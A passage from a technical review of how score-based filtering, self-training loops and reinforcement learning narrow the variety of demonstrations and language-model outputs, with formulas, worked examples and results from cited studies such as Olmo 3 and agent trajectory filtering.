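The two-style example can show how much of R's lost share is useful variety and how much is errors. Suppose demonstrations with a value of at least 8 complete the task, those below 8 fail, and values above 8 reflect only unneeded speed. Then 84% of L's demonstrations and 50% of R's succeed. Removing only the failures would lower R's share from 20% to 12.9%, while the top-half cutoff lowers it to 8.3%. Of the 11.7 percentage points that R loses under the cutoff, 7.1 come from removing failures, and the 4.6 that come from removing successes are the only loss of useful variety.

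Equally good alternatives can also pass the cutoff at different rates. The cooks who kept right in the narrow passage had lower Exchange Values only because fewer partners shared their habit.

Even a filter unrelated to behavior can remove styles, because it leaves fewer demonstrations. Discarding 20 of 40 players at random (40 is roughly the number in the human recordings of one Overcooked kitchen) has a 50% chance of eliminating a style that only one player uses, a 24% chance if two players use it, and a 5% chance if four do. A policy trained on the remaining 20 may also learn the surviving styles less accurately.

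Two comparisons would separate these effects. Training on a random subset of the same size shows how much of the diversity loss comes from having less data. Measuring diversity only among successes, as Karouzos and colleagues did, excludes any loss that comes from making fewer errors.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The score often includes luck, which has been left out so far. A cutoff on a noisy score favors behavior with variable results.

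Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a simple example. An agent chooses among three actions, and the data contain each equally often. One action always earns 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A policy cloned from these episodes earns

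$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

although the safe action alone would earn 1. By the pass-rate formula, the gamble must pay 1 about half the time. The filter keeps these wins and discards the losses from the same action, so in the kept data the gamble never fails. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The usual tests of filtering tend to hide this problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the common simulated walking tasks are fully or nearly deterministic, so an action sequence that worked once will work again. Omori and colleagues' large gains from filtering came mostly from such tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related proof that imitating high returns recovers the best policy only under strong conditions, including nearly deterministic dynamics. Multiplayer games rarely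 meet that condition, because each player's result also depends on who the partners are and what they happen to do.

Paster and colleagues propose averaging out the luck. Their method groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group gives no information about how chance events turned out, then gives each episode its group's average return. They compared it with a model that takes a desired return as input, which is a close relative of filtering. On a scale where 1 is the best possible expected score, the method raised the result from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048. Like EV-Clustering, the method would tend to make a cutoff keep or drop whole groups.

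Luck can also affect the scores of some behaviors more than others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, and every score is correct on average, but one group's scores are noisier. If the selector keeps exactly half of all candidates by score alone, both groups pass at the same rate. If the selector keeps fewer, the noisier group is overrepresented, because more of its members get very high scores by luck. If the selector keeps more, that group is underrepresented, because more of its members get very low scores.

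For demonstrations, the wider spread of R in the earlier example could be entirely noise. Suppose both styles have a true quality with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The scores measure L exactly, but add an error with a standard deviation of 3.46 to R, so that R's scores have a standard deviation of 4. A top-tenth cutoff again raises R to 46% of the data, but R's high scores now mean much less. Given a score $\hat w$, the expected true quality is

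$$E[w \mid \hat w] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(\hat w-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is that of the error. For R the fraction is one quarter, so a score of 14 implies an expected quality of only 11. The table compares three ways to keep a tenth of the data.

| What the filter keeps | R's share | Average true quality |
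|---|---|---|
| The highest scores | 46% | 12.7 |
| The top tenth of each style | 20% | 13.2 |
| The highest expected quality, given the noise | 2% | 13.3 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, equal selection rates give higher true quality than ranking by raw score whenever the two rules differ. But the best rule for average quality nearly eliminates R, even though R's only problem is that its good demonstrations are hard to identify. That rule also requires knowing how noisy each score is.

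Rare styles are especially vulnerable to this because scores based on less data tend to be noisier. A filter that ignores the noise may keep the examples of a rare style that scored well by luck, while one that corrects for it may keep almost none. The hockey method described earlier corrects for noise by pulling ratings based on little data toward zero. In the example, this correction raises average quality only 0.1 above what equal selection rates achieve.

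Answer checkers for language models can also be wrong. If a checker misjudges 10% of answers at random, a method that is right 80% of the time passes 74% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time passes 42% of the time. Random errors narrow the gap in pass rates, which weakens selection without reversing it. Errors that correlate with the model's own mistakes can favor the wrong behavior. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about noisy checkers to this difference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested reinforcement learning rather than filtering, using a model's own wrong answers as the reference solutions. Compared with training on clean data, reward was 149% higher and the entropy of the model's outputs was 9% lower on average.

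### What happens when filtering is repeated

A filter on recorded human play usually runs once. But if each policy learns from the filtered output of the previous one, small differences in pass rate can add up.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze such a loop. In each round, a model generates $K$ candidates, and a curator picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of candidate $x$. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. If $p_t$ is the distribution in round $t$, the next one is

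$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\,E\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_2)+\dots+w(x_K)}\right],$$

where $w(x)$ stands for $e^{r(x)}$ and the expectation is over the competing candidates $x_2$ to $x_K$. The factor $H_t(x)$ is thus $K$ times the chance that the curator picks $x$ from a set that contains it. This is the pass-rate formula with a soft preference in place of a cutoff. The factor $H_t$ cannot exceed $K$, so showing the curator only a few candidates limits how fast the distribution can change.

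As the number of candidates grows, $H_t(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average, and after $t$ rounds the distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{t\,r(x)}$. Suppose two styles start at 80% and 20%, and the rarer style's reward is 0.1 lower. Its share falls to 8.4% after 10 rounds and to 0.17% after 50. Ten rounds of this mild preference reduce the rarer style's share about as much as a single top-half cutoff did in the first example.

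Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\mathbb{1}(r(x)=r_*)}{P_0(r=r_*)},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the initial model can reach. Convergence here means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_*\,\|\,p_t)$, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, goes to zero. In words, every output below the top reward disappears, and the outputs that share the top reward keep their original proportions.

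The proof tracks the average of $e^{r(x)}$, which rises in each round by at least $(K-1)/K$ times the variance of $e^{r(x)}$, divided by $e^{r_*}$. Since the average cannot rise above $e^{r_*}$, the variance must shrink to zero, which happens only when all outputs have the same reward.

The theorem assumes that the reward is fixed and has an upper limit, that the initial model gives positive probability to outputs with exactly the maximum reward, and that each new model trains only on curated outputs and learns their distribution perfectly. If the initial model gives no probability to maximum-reward outputs but can produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum, the average reward still approaches the maximum, but the distribution need not converge in the same sense.

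The theorem therefore predicts a loss of variety but not necessarily a collapse to one output. If ten solutions share the top reward, the policy keeps all ten in their original proportions. But exact ties are unlikely when the reward is a continuous score such as speed or a rater's opinion, so one solution is almost always slightly ahead and eventually displaces the others.

A fixed pass-or-fail check gives all correct answers the same reward. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, everything it generates passes, and later rounds of filtering change nothing. In practice, a model may learn which method to choose without learning to carry it out more reliably. Each round then shifts the distribution further toward the method that succeeds more often. If two methods start with equal shares and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, their shares after 20 rounds would be about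 91% and 9%.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's estimated probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model came to produce only airplanes. The classes also became steadily more unbalanced when the reward was just the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others and images from those classes passed the filter more often. When two-thirds of the training data in each round were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

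### Curators who disagree

Real curators have different tastes, and one might hope that their disagreement would preserve variety. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theorem to this case by adding a random term $\varepsilon(x)$ to the reward, which varies from one judgment to the next. The limit has the same form as before, except that the surviving outputs are those that maximize

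$$Q(x) = E\big[e^{r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\big].$$

Disagreement changes which outputs survive, but outputs below the highest average still disappear. The proof requires the random term to have the same distribution for every output when the number of candidates is finite, but allows some outputs to be more controversial than others when it is infinite.

In that second case, controversy helps an output. Suppose half the raters give one output a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, while all raters give another output 1. The divisive output has a lower average reward, 0 against 1, but it ranks higher because its $Q$ is 3.76 against 2.72. The exponential gives strong approval more weight than strong disapproval, much as a strict cutoff favors behavior with variable scores.

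Zhao and colleagues also show that if some outputs are nearly as good as the best, a small change in the rewards can change the limit completely, replacing all the surviving outputs with different ones. Which of several almost equally good behaviors survives may thus depend on a detail of the scoring.

Mixing in data from a fixed reference source, such as real data or the initial model, makes the outcome more stable. With $K$ candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence to a unique limit if the reference data make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of each round's training data, which is over 75% for $K=4$. Whether the loop also converges with less reference data is an open question.

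Curators who disagree may also filter one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that selects training data and a public that selects what to share. If the outputs favored by the company and the public partly overlap, only the overlap survives, leaving less variety than either curator would alone. A later section covers other possible effects of alternating between conflicting rewards.

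More realistic loops can behave differently. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They find that more curation can make a model fit its users' preferences less well in the long run, which cannot happen in the single-model theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed as the models change.

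### Reinforcement learning can break ties

Exact filtering preserves the proportions of behaviors that pass equally often. Reinforcement learning, which many developers use for the same purpose, may not. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only their weights $w_i$, which it computes from adjustable scores with the softmax function. For two policies that share the top reward $r_*$, gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar r$ gives

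$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i-w_j)(r_*-\bar r).$$

If $w_i$ starts out larger than $w_j$, the right side is positive until the average reward reaches its maximum. The more common policy becomes even more common relative to the other, although it is no better, because a policy's score grows in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Narrowing after reinforcement learning is therefore not good evidence about what a filter would do.

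Barzdukas and colleagues also show how selection can change behavior in situations where it was never applied. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions marked A correctly and refused those marked B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A only. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions marked A and fell from 0.40 to zero on those marked B, although the underlying questions were the same.

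A correctness filter on the A questions would probably do the same, since Bob refuses them all and so never passes. The setup is artificial, and the model had learned to tie its answers to a name. Still, when a model links several habits, a filter that rejects one may remove the others too.

### Imitation without a cutoff

The pass-rate formula assumes that the policy learns the shares in its data exactly. Real policies learn from limited data, so imitation can introduce errors with or without a filter. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that these errors can make a policy either less or more varied than its data.

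They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $p$ over possible outputs, this is $C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$, and lower values mean more variety. The 80/20 split of L and R has a collision probability of 0.68. Now let $q$ be the model after fine-tuning on a random sample from $p$, and let $b = E[q]-p$ be its bias, the average error over many repetitions with fresh samples. Then

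$$E[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p^{\top}b.$$

The first term, the variance of the model across repetitions, can only make the model less varied than its target. For example, a policy that copies the frequencies in ten random demonstrations has no bias, but some samples contain nine L's and others six, so the expected collision probability is 0.712 rather than 0.68.

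The squared bias also lowers variety, but the last term can have either sign. It is negative if the model gives too little probability to the target's common outputs, as happens early in training when a model starts with evenly spread guesses. For example, a model that has moved halfway from an even split to 80/20 chooses L 65% of the time. Its collision probability is 0.545, so it is more varied than the demonstrators.

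Skobelev and colleagues tested this with small models trained on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each of two languages, they trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and not varied enough at most larger ones.

They also fine-tuned four existing language models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities between 1.6 and 2.9 times those of human respondents. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples sometimes widened the gap. One model started close to the human level, rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey early in fine-tuning, and then recovered.

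On programming problems, two of the models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward the human level. These results are evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning always makes a model's output less varied, although they all concern text rather than policies that act over many steps.

A mathematical bound supports the same conclusion. The difference between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so a model that fits its target closely must also have nearly the right amount of variety. However, a model with the right amount of variety may still fit its target poorly, since a policy that goes left 20% of the time has the same collision probability as one that goes left 80% of the time.

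A cutoff leaves fewer demonstrations, which tends to increase the errors just described, though more data can correct them. The cutoff also changes the distribution the policy is trained to match, and this change remains however much data comes through the same filter. In the two-style example, more demonstrations from above the top-half cutoff would bring the policy closer to using R 8.3% of the time, rather than the original 20%.

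## Language models fine-tuned on their accepted outputs

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a language model writes its own demonstrations and is then trained on the ones that pass a check. Recordings of human play already exist when filtering begins, but developers can generate as many of these demonstrations as their budget allows. The check is only one of several points at which the procedure can lose variety.

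### The procedure

One round has five steps:

1. Collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Sample $k$ answers to each problem from the current model, with no feedback between attempts.
3. Run the checker on every answer and discard those that fail.
4. Thin out the rest. Some developers remove duplicates, and some keep only one answer per problem.
5. Fine-tune the model on what remains.

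Developers may then repeat the round with the new model.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) describes a version whose last step is behavior cloning with the cutoff loss $L_c$. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the value $v$ is the checker's score, one or zero.

Fine-tuning language models on their own accepted outputs dates from 2022, when a method called STaR repeatedly fine-tuned a model on the explanations it had generated that led to correct answers (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026, *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*). Yuan and colleagues described the procedure under its present name in 2023. Developers now use it widely, often as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

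According to the pass-rate formula, the check alone should leave the correct answers to a problem in their original proportions, although methods that often produce wrong answers will make up a smaller share of what remains than they did before the check. Any other loss of diversity must come from sampling too few answers, from the thinning in step 4, or from imperfect learning in step 5.

### Which correct answers reach the training data

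Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with method A in half of its samples and with method B in a tenth, and fails in the rest. With eight samples per problem, B's share of the training data depends heavily on the rule for thinning the accepted samples.

| What the developer keeps for each problem | B's share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Every correct answer | 17% |
| One correct answer, chosen at random | 17% |
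| One correct answer per method | 36% |
| The shortest correct answer, if B's answers are always longer | 0.3% |

The last rule keeps B only if at least one of the eight samples used B and none used A. It is a second filter, on length, which Liu and colleagues applied in their logic experiments by keeping the shortest accepted answer.

Removing duplicates helps B only if the developer can tell the methods apart. A checker that compares final results doesn't test which method produced them, so if the developer uses the same comparison to find duplicates, a correct solution by A and a correct solution by B count as one. Comparing the full text instead keeps both of two copies of A that differ in one variable name.

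Keeping different solutions seems to improve results. According to Liu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues observed that the gain from this kind of training rises with the number of distinct correct solution paths rather than the number of samples. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compares training on one solution per problem with training on two to five different ones. Training on several solutions gave better results, and the advantage generally grew with their number. Compared with training on single solutions, it made outputs more varied on problems that the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but less varied on problems it almost always solved.

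The checker also accepts correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice logic questions and checked only the chosen option. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, and the reasoning attached to that guess then enters the training data as a good example.

Correctness also doesn't indicate whether the model needs the example. Of the problems with an accepted answer, Llama 3.1 8B already solved about two-thirds in a single direct attempt, and Qwen2.5 7B solved over 96%. Training on all accepted problems raised single-attempt accuracy for all three models on both tests, by between 1.0 and 18.4 percentage points, and Qwen gained the least. Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller, fixed budget. Using it only on problems that the model first failed and then solved within eight samples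 beat a random choice by 1.6 points on average. Problems that no sample solves never enter the training data, which a later section covers.

### One attempt and many attempts

If training concentrates a model on fewer solutions, success within a few attempts should rise while success within many attempts stalls or falls. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for this pattern in a toy domain. A 4-billion-parameter model received two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and had to write a short program to perform it. An interpreter checked each program on further examples, and the model was trained for two rounds on its accepted programs.

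Gurung and colleagues used a model of the same size on competitive programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They sampled either 4 or 64 answers to each training problem and kept the correct ones. The table shows success rates in percent, before and after training.

| Test | Few attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 46.0 → 53.0 (pass@8) | 68.0 → 61.5 |
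| Strozzi, harder tasks | 38.0 → 46.0 (pass@8) | 57.5 → 52.5 |
| Gurung and colleagues, familiar problem set, 4 samples | 0.5 → 0.7 (pass@1) | 21.9 → 19.8 |
| Gurung and colleagues, familiar problem set, 64 samples | 0.5 → 1.0 (pass@1) | 21.9 → 21.5 |
| Gurung and colleagues, two other problem sets, 4 samples | 0.2 → 0.2 (pass@1) | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| Gurung and colleagues, two other problem sets, 64 samples | 0.2 → 0.2 (pass@1) | 5.2 → 6.5 |

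In Strozzi's small domain, the starting model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. On the easier tasks, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 64 raised the starting model's score by 22 points and the trained model's by 8.5. Meanwhile, the accepted programs seemed to become more varied, going from 2.8 to 4.1 distinct programs per solved task, though some of that increase probably came from the higher success rate, which left more programs to count. Either way, the variety of the training data was a poor guide to how varied the trained model would be.

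Gurung and colleagues' figures show a much weaker effect, and in one case an improvement. The loss at 64 attempts was smaller when they drew more samples per problem. That fits the idea that small samples miss rare solutions, but the differences are slight.

The sampling method mattered far more than filtering for correctness. In another version, the model first listed several approaches to each problem and then wrote a solution for each approach. With only four solutions per problem, training on the correct ones raised pass@64 on the familiar problem set from 21.9% to 30.2%, and training on only the incorrect ones raised it to 29.1%. Varied sampling added about 10 points over ordinary sampling, and checking for correctness added about 1.

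This comparison probably makes the incorrect solutions look better than they are. On such hard problems they greatly outnumber the correct ones, so there were likely more of them to train on. Listing approaches first may also improve the reasoning, not just vary it. The result concerns problems that the model almost never solves, where the checker has few correct solutions to select.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,500 school mathematics problems, keeping the shortest correct answer out of eight for each problem. After training on these filtered answers, the model's outputs were more varied on all three measures in all three training runs. For instance, the number of distinct final answers in 32 attempts rose by about 0.6 per problem.

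Much of this extra variety was probably error, because each problem has one right answer and accuracy fell by one to two points. On harder problems from another test, single-attempt accuracy fell by at least three points. Rath and colleagues examined correct answers separately, but they compared them with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, not those of the starting model. The experiment therefore does not show whether filtering made the correct answers more varied.

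### Narrowing without a checker

Testing whether the checker causes the narrowing requires a run without it, which Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide in *SPECTRUM*. They trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own programs for five rounds. In each round, the model generated 16 programs for each of 291 tasks, and the researchers added all of them to the training data, including wrong, empty and duplicate ones.

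Pass@1 still rose, from 37.9% to 41.5%, while pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. The number of distinct correct programs in 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5 per task. (Two programs count as the same if their syntax trees match once superficial differences are gone.)

A model that succeeds more often has more chances to produce something new, so Long and colleagues also compared equal numbers of correct programs. If $q_j$ is the share of correct programs with structure $j$, the expected number of different structures among $b$ correct programs is

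$$D_b = \sum_j \big[1-(1-q_j)^b\big].$$

$D_b$ is the expected number of distinct structures among $b$ draws. With two structures and $b=4$, it is 1.88 for an even split and 1.34 for a 90/10 split, although pass@k is the same for both at every $k$. In the experiment, $D_4$ fell from 3.36 to 2.86.

A model that repeatedly imitates itself can therefore become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many, even without a filter for correctness. The sampling settings are a likely cause, because common settings favor tokens that are already probable and so act as a mild filter. In a smaller test, when Long and colleagues spread the samples more widely, $D_4$ after five rounds was 3.27 rather than 2.75, but pass@1 dropped to 36.0%. All these figures come from single training runs.

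Strozzi's model lost 5 to 6.5 points at 64 attempts and Long and colleagues' model lost only 1.6, so the checker may add to the effect, though the models, tasks and numbers of rounds also differ. By contrast, *No Model Required* (2026) reports that selecting texts with novel phrasing slowed the loss of variety over repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

### The Olmo 3 study

Assistants in everyday use are trained in several stages, on data from many sources. In the Olmo 3 study mentioned earlier, Karouzos and colleagues traced where in this sequence the variety disappears. Olmo 3's developers publish the model after each stage, so the researchers could test 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and sampled 16 answers per prompt with the same settings throughout. Their main measure of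 semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the answers.

The versions belong to three lines that share one base model:

- The Think line starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning follows, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning.
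- The Instruct line has the same three stages, but it begins from the Think model after its first stage. Its 2.2 million examples come from a wider range of sources and leave out the reasoning.
- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks.

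| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning on two teachers' solutions caused most of the Think line's loss of diversity. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model, and its broader data restored about two-fifths of the diversity that the Think data had removed. Preference tuning then removed most of that gain, and the two lines ended with almost the same diversity. The recovery agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them. However, retraining a narrowed model might widen its outputs somewhat whatever the data.

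RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because these models had improved little, and a model that changes little will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

Some of the lost variety, as mentioned earlier, consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part on six tasks with checkable answers by computing diversity once over all outputs ($D_a$) and once over correct outputs only ($D_c$). The part of the loss that is real narrowing is

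$$\frac{D_c^{\text{before}} - D_c^{\text{after}}}{D_a^{\text{before}} - D_a^{\text{after}}}.$$

If diversity falls by 0.20 across all outputs and by 0.10 among correct ones, narrowing accounts for half the loss and the removal of errors accounts for the rest. Narrowing accounted for between 57% and 64% of the loss on mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval, compared with the figures given earlier of 38% on MBPP, also a programming test, and 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

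These shares are approximate. $D_c$ can be computed only for prompts with at least two correct answers, so a better model's average includes harder prompts than the base model's. The measure also compares programs as if they were ordinary text. A comparison of program structure suggests more narrowing, with a diversity of 0.53 among the Think model's correct programs on HumanEval and 0.89 among the base model's on MBPP, but these are different benchmarks.

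The narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. A common method is to take the most frequent answer, which helps only if the errors differ from one another. On an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were each right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

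The study also shows that measures of wording can mislead, because a model can tell more similar stories in more varied words. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Lost variety is hard to recover. Switching off the Think models' reasoning did not restore it and made them less accurate. Raising the sampling temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 language models and found valid and invalid tokens mixed together among the unlikely ones. A higher temperature therefore adds much nonsense along with the rare good continuations.

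These results test a cutoff only indirectly. The Think data came from two teachers, so the result is evidence about imitating few sources, which is also what a very strict demonstrator filter would leave. But the Think and Instruct data differ in tasks and format as well as number of sources. A proper test would rank many teachers on the same prompts and train one model on the best two, another on the best ten, and another on all of them.

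### Why reinforcement learning narrows outputs

Reinforcement learning with the same kind of checker often has a similar result. Rath and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way beat their base models at small $k$ but fell behind once $k$ reached the tens to hundreds. Rath and colleagues also tested GRPO, a common method that rewards each answer according to how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. GRPO lowered all three measures of variety that rejection-sampling fine-tuning had raised, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. The GRPO model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording than the filtered model's, although differences in wording are only weak evidence of differences in method.

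Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase diversity. Rath and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO made the outputs of two larger models less predictable. Strozzi describes ProRL, a project in which much longer training raised pass@k at every $k$. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning slightly increased the Think model's average diversity and slightly reduced the Instruct model's, but on GSM8K it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

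Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of the narrowing. They consider training that maximizes

$$E_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat r(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\tau$ is an output and $\hat r$ is one for correct outputs that came up in sampling and zero for everything else. The second term penalizes distance from the base model, with strength $\beta$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$.

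Gai and colleagues derive two biases from this. First, a correct output that was already likely is more likely to be sampled and rewarded. In 64 samples, an output with a 1% probability appears 47% of the time, and one with a 0.1% probability appears 6% of the time. Second, the likelier output gains more probability. The second bias does not by itself reduce variety among correct outputs. If all of them earn the reward, the formula multiplies each one's probability by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same, as under an exact filter. The first bias does narrow the policy, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same bias because its second step also misses rare solutions.

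Rejection-sampling fine-tuning fits the policy to a data set that stays fixed for the whole round. In reinforcement learning, the policy's current probabilities determine which answers it trains on, and each update changes those probabilities. As Barzdukas and colleagues showed in their analysis, the more common of two equally good behaviors then becomes even more common. The penalty in Gai and colleagues' formula would preserve the proportions at the optimum, but Rath and colleagues' GRPO runs and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning both omit it. Drawing more samples or changing the thinning rule can keep rare solutions in a filtered data set, but neither removes the advantage that common answers have in reinforcement learning.

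### Stricter filters for agents

Developers of agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, have tried filters based on more than the final result. These filters have raised average performance considerably.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, collected about 20,000 task records (trajectories) from several strong models. A language model graded each turn on whether it served the goal ($g$), how efficient it was ($e$), how well it used the available information ($i$) and whether it verified results ($v$). The score for a turn is

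$$s = g\,(0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v),$$

so a turn that pursues an irrelevant goal scores zero however efficient it is. The average over all turns is the process score. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, either on 5,000 random trajectories with correct outcomes or on the 5,000 correct ones with the highest process scores. The table shows results on 229 tasks with three attempts each, for random selection and then for filtering.

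| Model | Passed at least once (Pass@3) | Passed all three times | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 44 | 8 → 12 | 0.326 → 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 → 73 | 16 → 21 | 0.479 → 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 → 86 | 22 → 30 | 0.551 → 0.637 |

Wu and colleagues report gains in Pass@3 of 10, 16 and 19 without a percent sign. These are almost certainly numbers of tasks, because if the filtered 80B model's Pass@3 of 86 were a percentage, it would be well above the 76.4% of Claude Opus 4.7, which led the same test and had a much higher average task score. If so, the gains are about 4, 7 and 8 percentage points on the 229 tasks.

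The test also favors the filter, because an attempt must reach a process score of 0.60 to pass, and the filter selected on that same score. The average task score avoids this problem, since it depends on task completion, safety and recovery from tool errors. The improvement is real, because the average task score rose by 0.08 to 0.09 for all three models.

This is one of the better tests of a stricter cutoff because both data sets were the same size and contained only successes. It shows no sign of harm from the stricter filter. But three attempts are too few to reveal the kind of loss Strozzi saw at 64, and the comparison did not measure how many different ways the agents solved a task.

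Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, compared two kinds of filter on trajectories from agents that improve small language models by choosing data and running the training. A behavior filter removed trajectories with bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at the errors. An outcome filter removed trajectories in which the small model did not improve. On the test scale, 0 means no improvement over the untrained small model and 100 means matching its official instruction-tuned version.

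| Filter | Score | Settings improved, of 12 | Settings with a completed training run, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 30.66 | 7 | 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 | 12 |

The agent scored 5.80 without any of this training. The gap between the two single filters is too small to rank them, since the outcome filter led to improvements in one more setting despite its lower score. The advantage of using both filters is much larger. Gao and colleagues do not report how many trajectories remained after each single filter, so some of the differences could come from the amount of data.

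Both studies fit the distinction between removing errors and removing alternatives. A trajectory can reach the right result despite aimless searches or a wrong setting, and a filter on the result alone keeps those faults for the next model to copy. Filtering on behavior removes them. Neither study tested whether it also removes unusual but sound ways of working, which depends on what the graders count as a fault. Gao and colleagues' results include one possible sign of harm from filtering. The outcome filter discarded most attempts at hard mathematics tasks because they rarely produced a measurable improvement, and the agent trained with both filters scored zero on the competition mathematics part of the test.

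## Quality against variety in robot demonstrations

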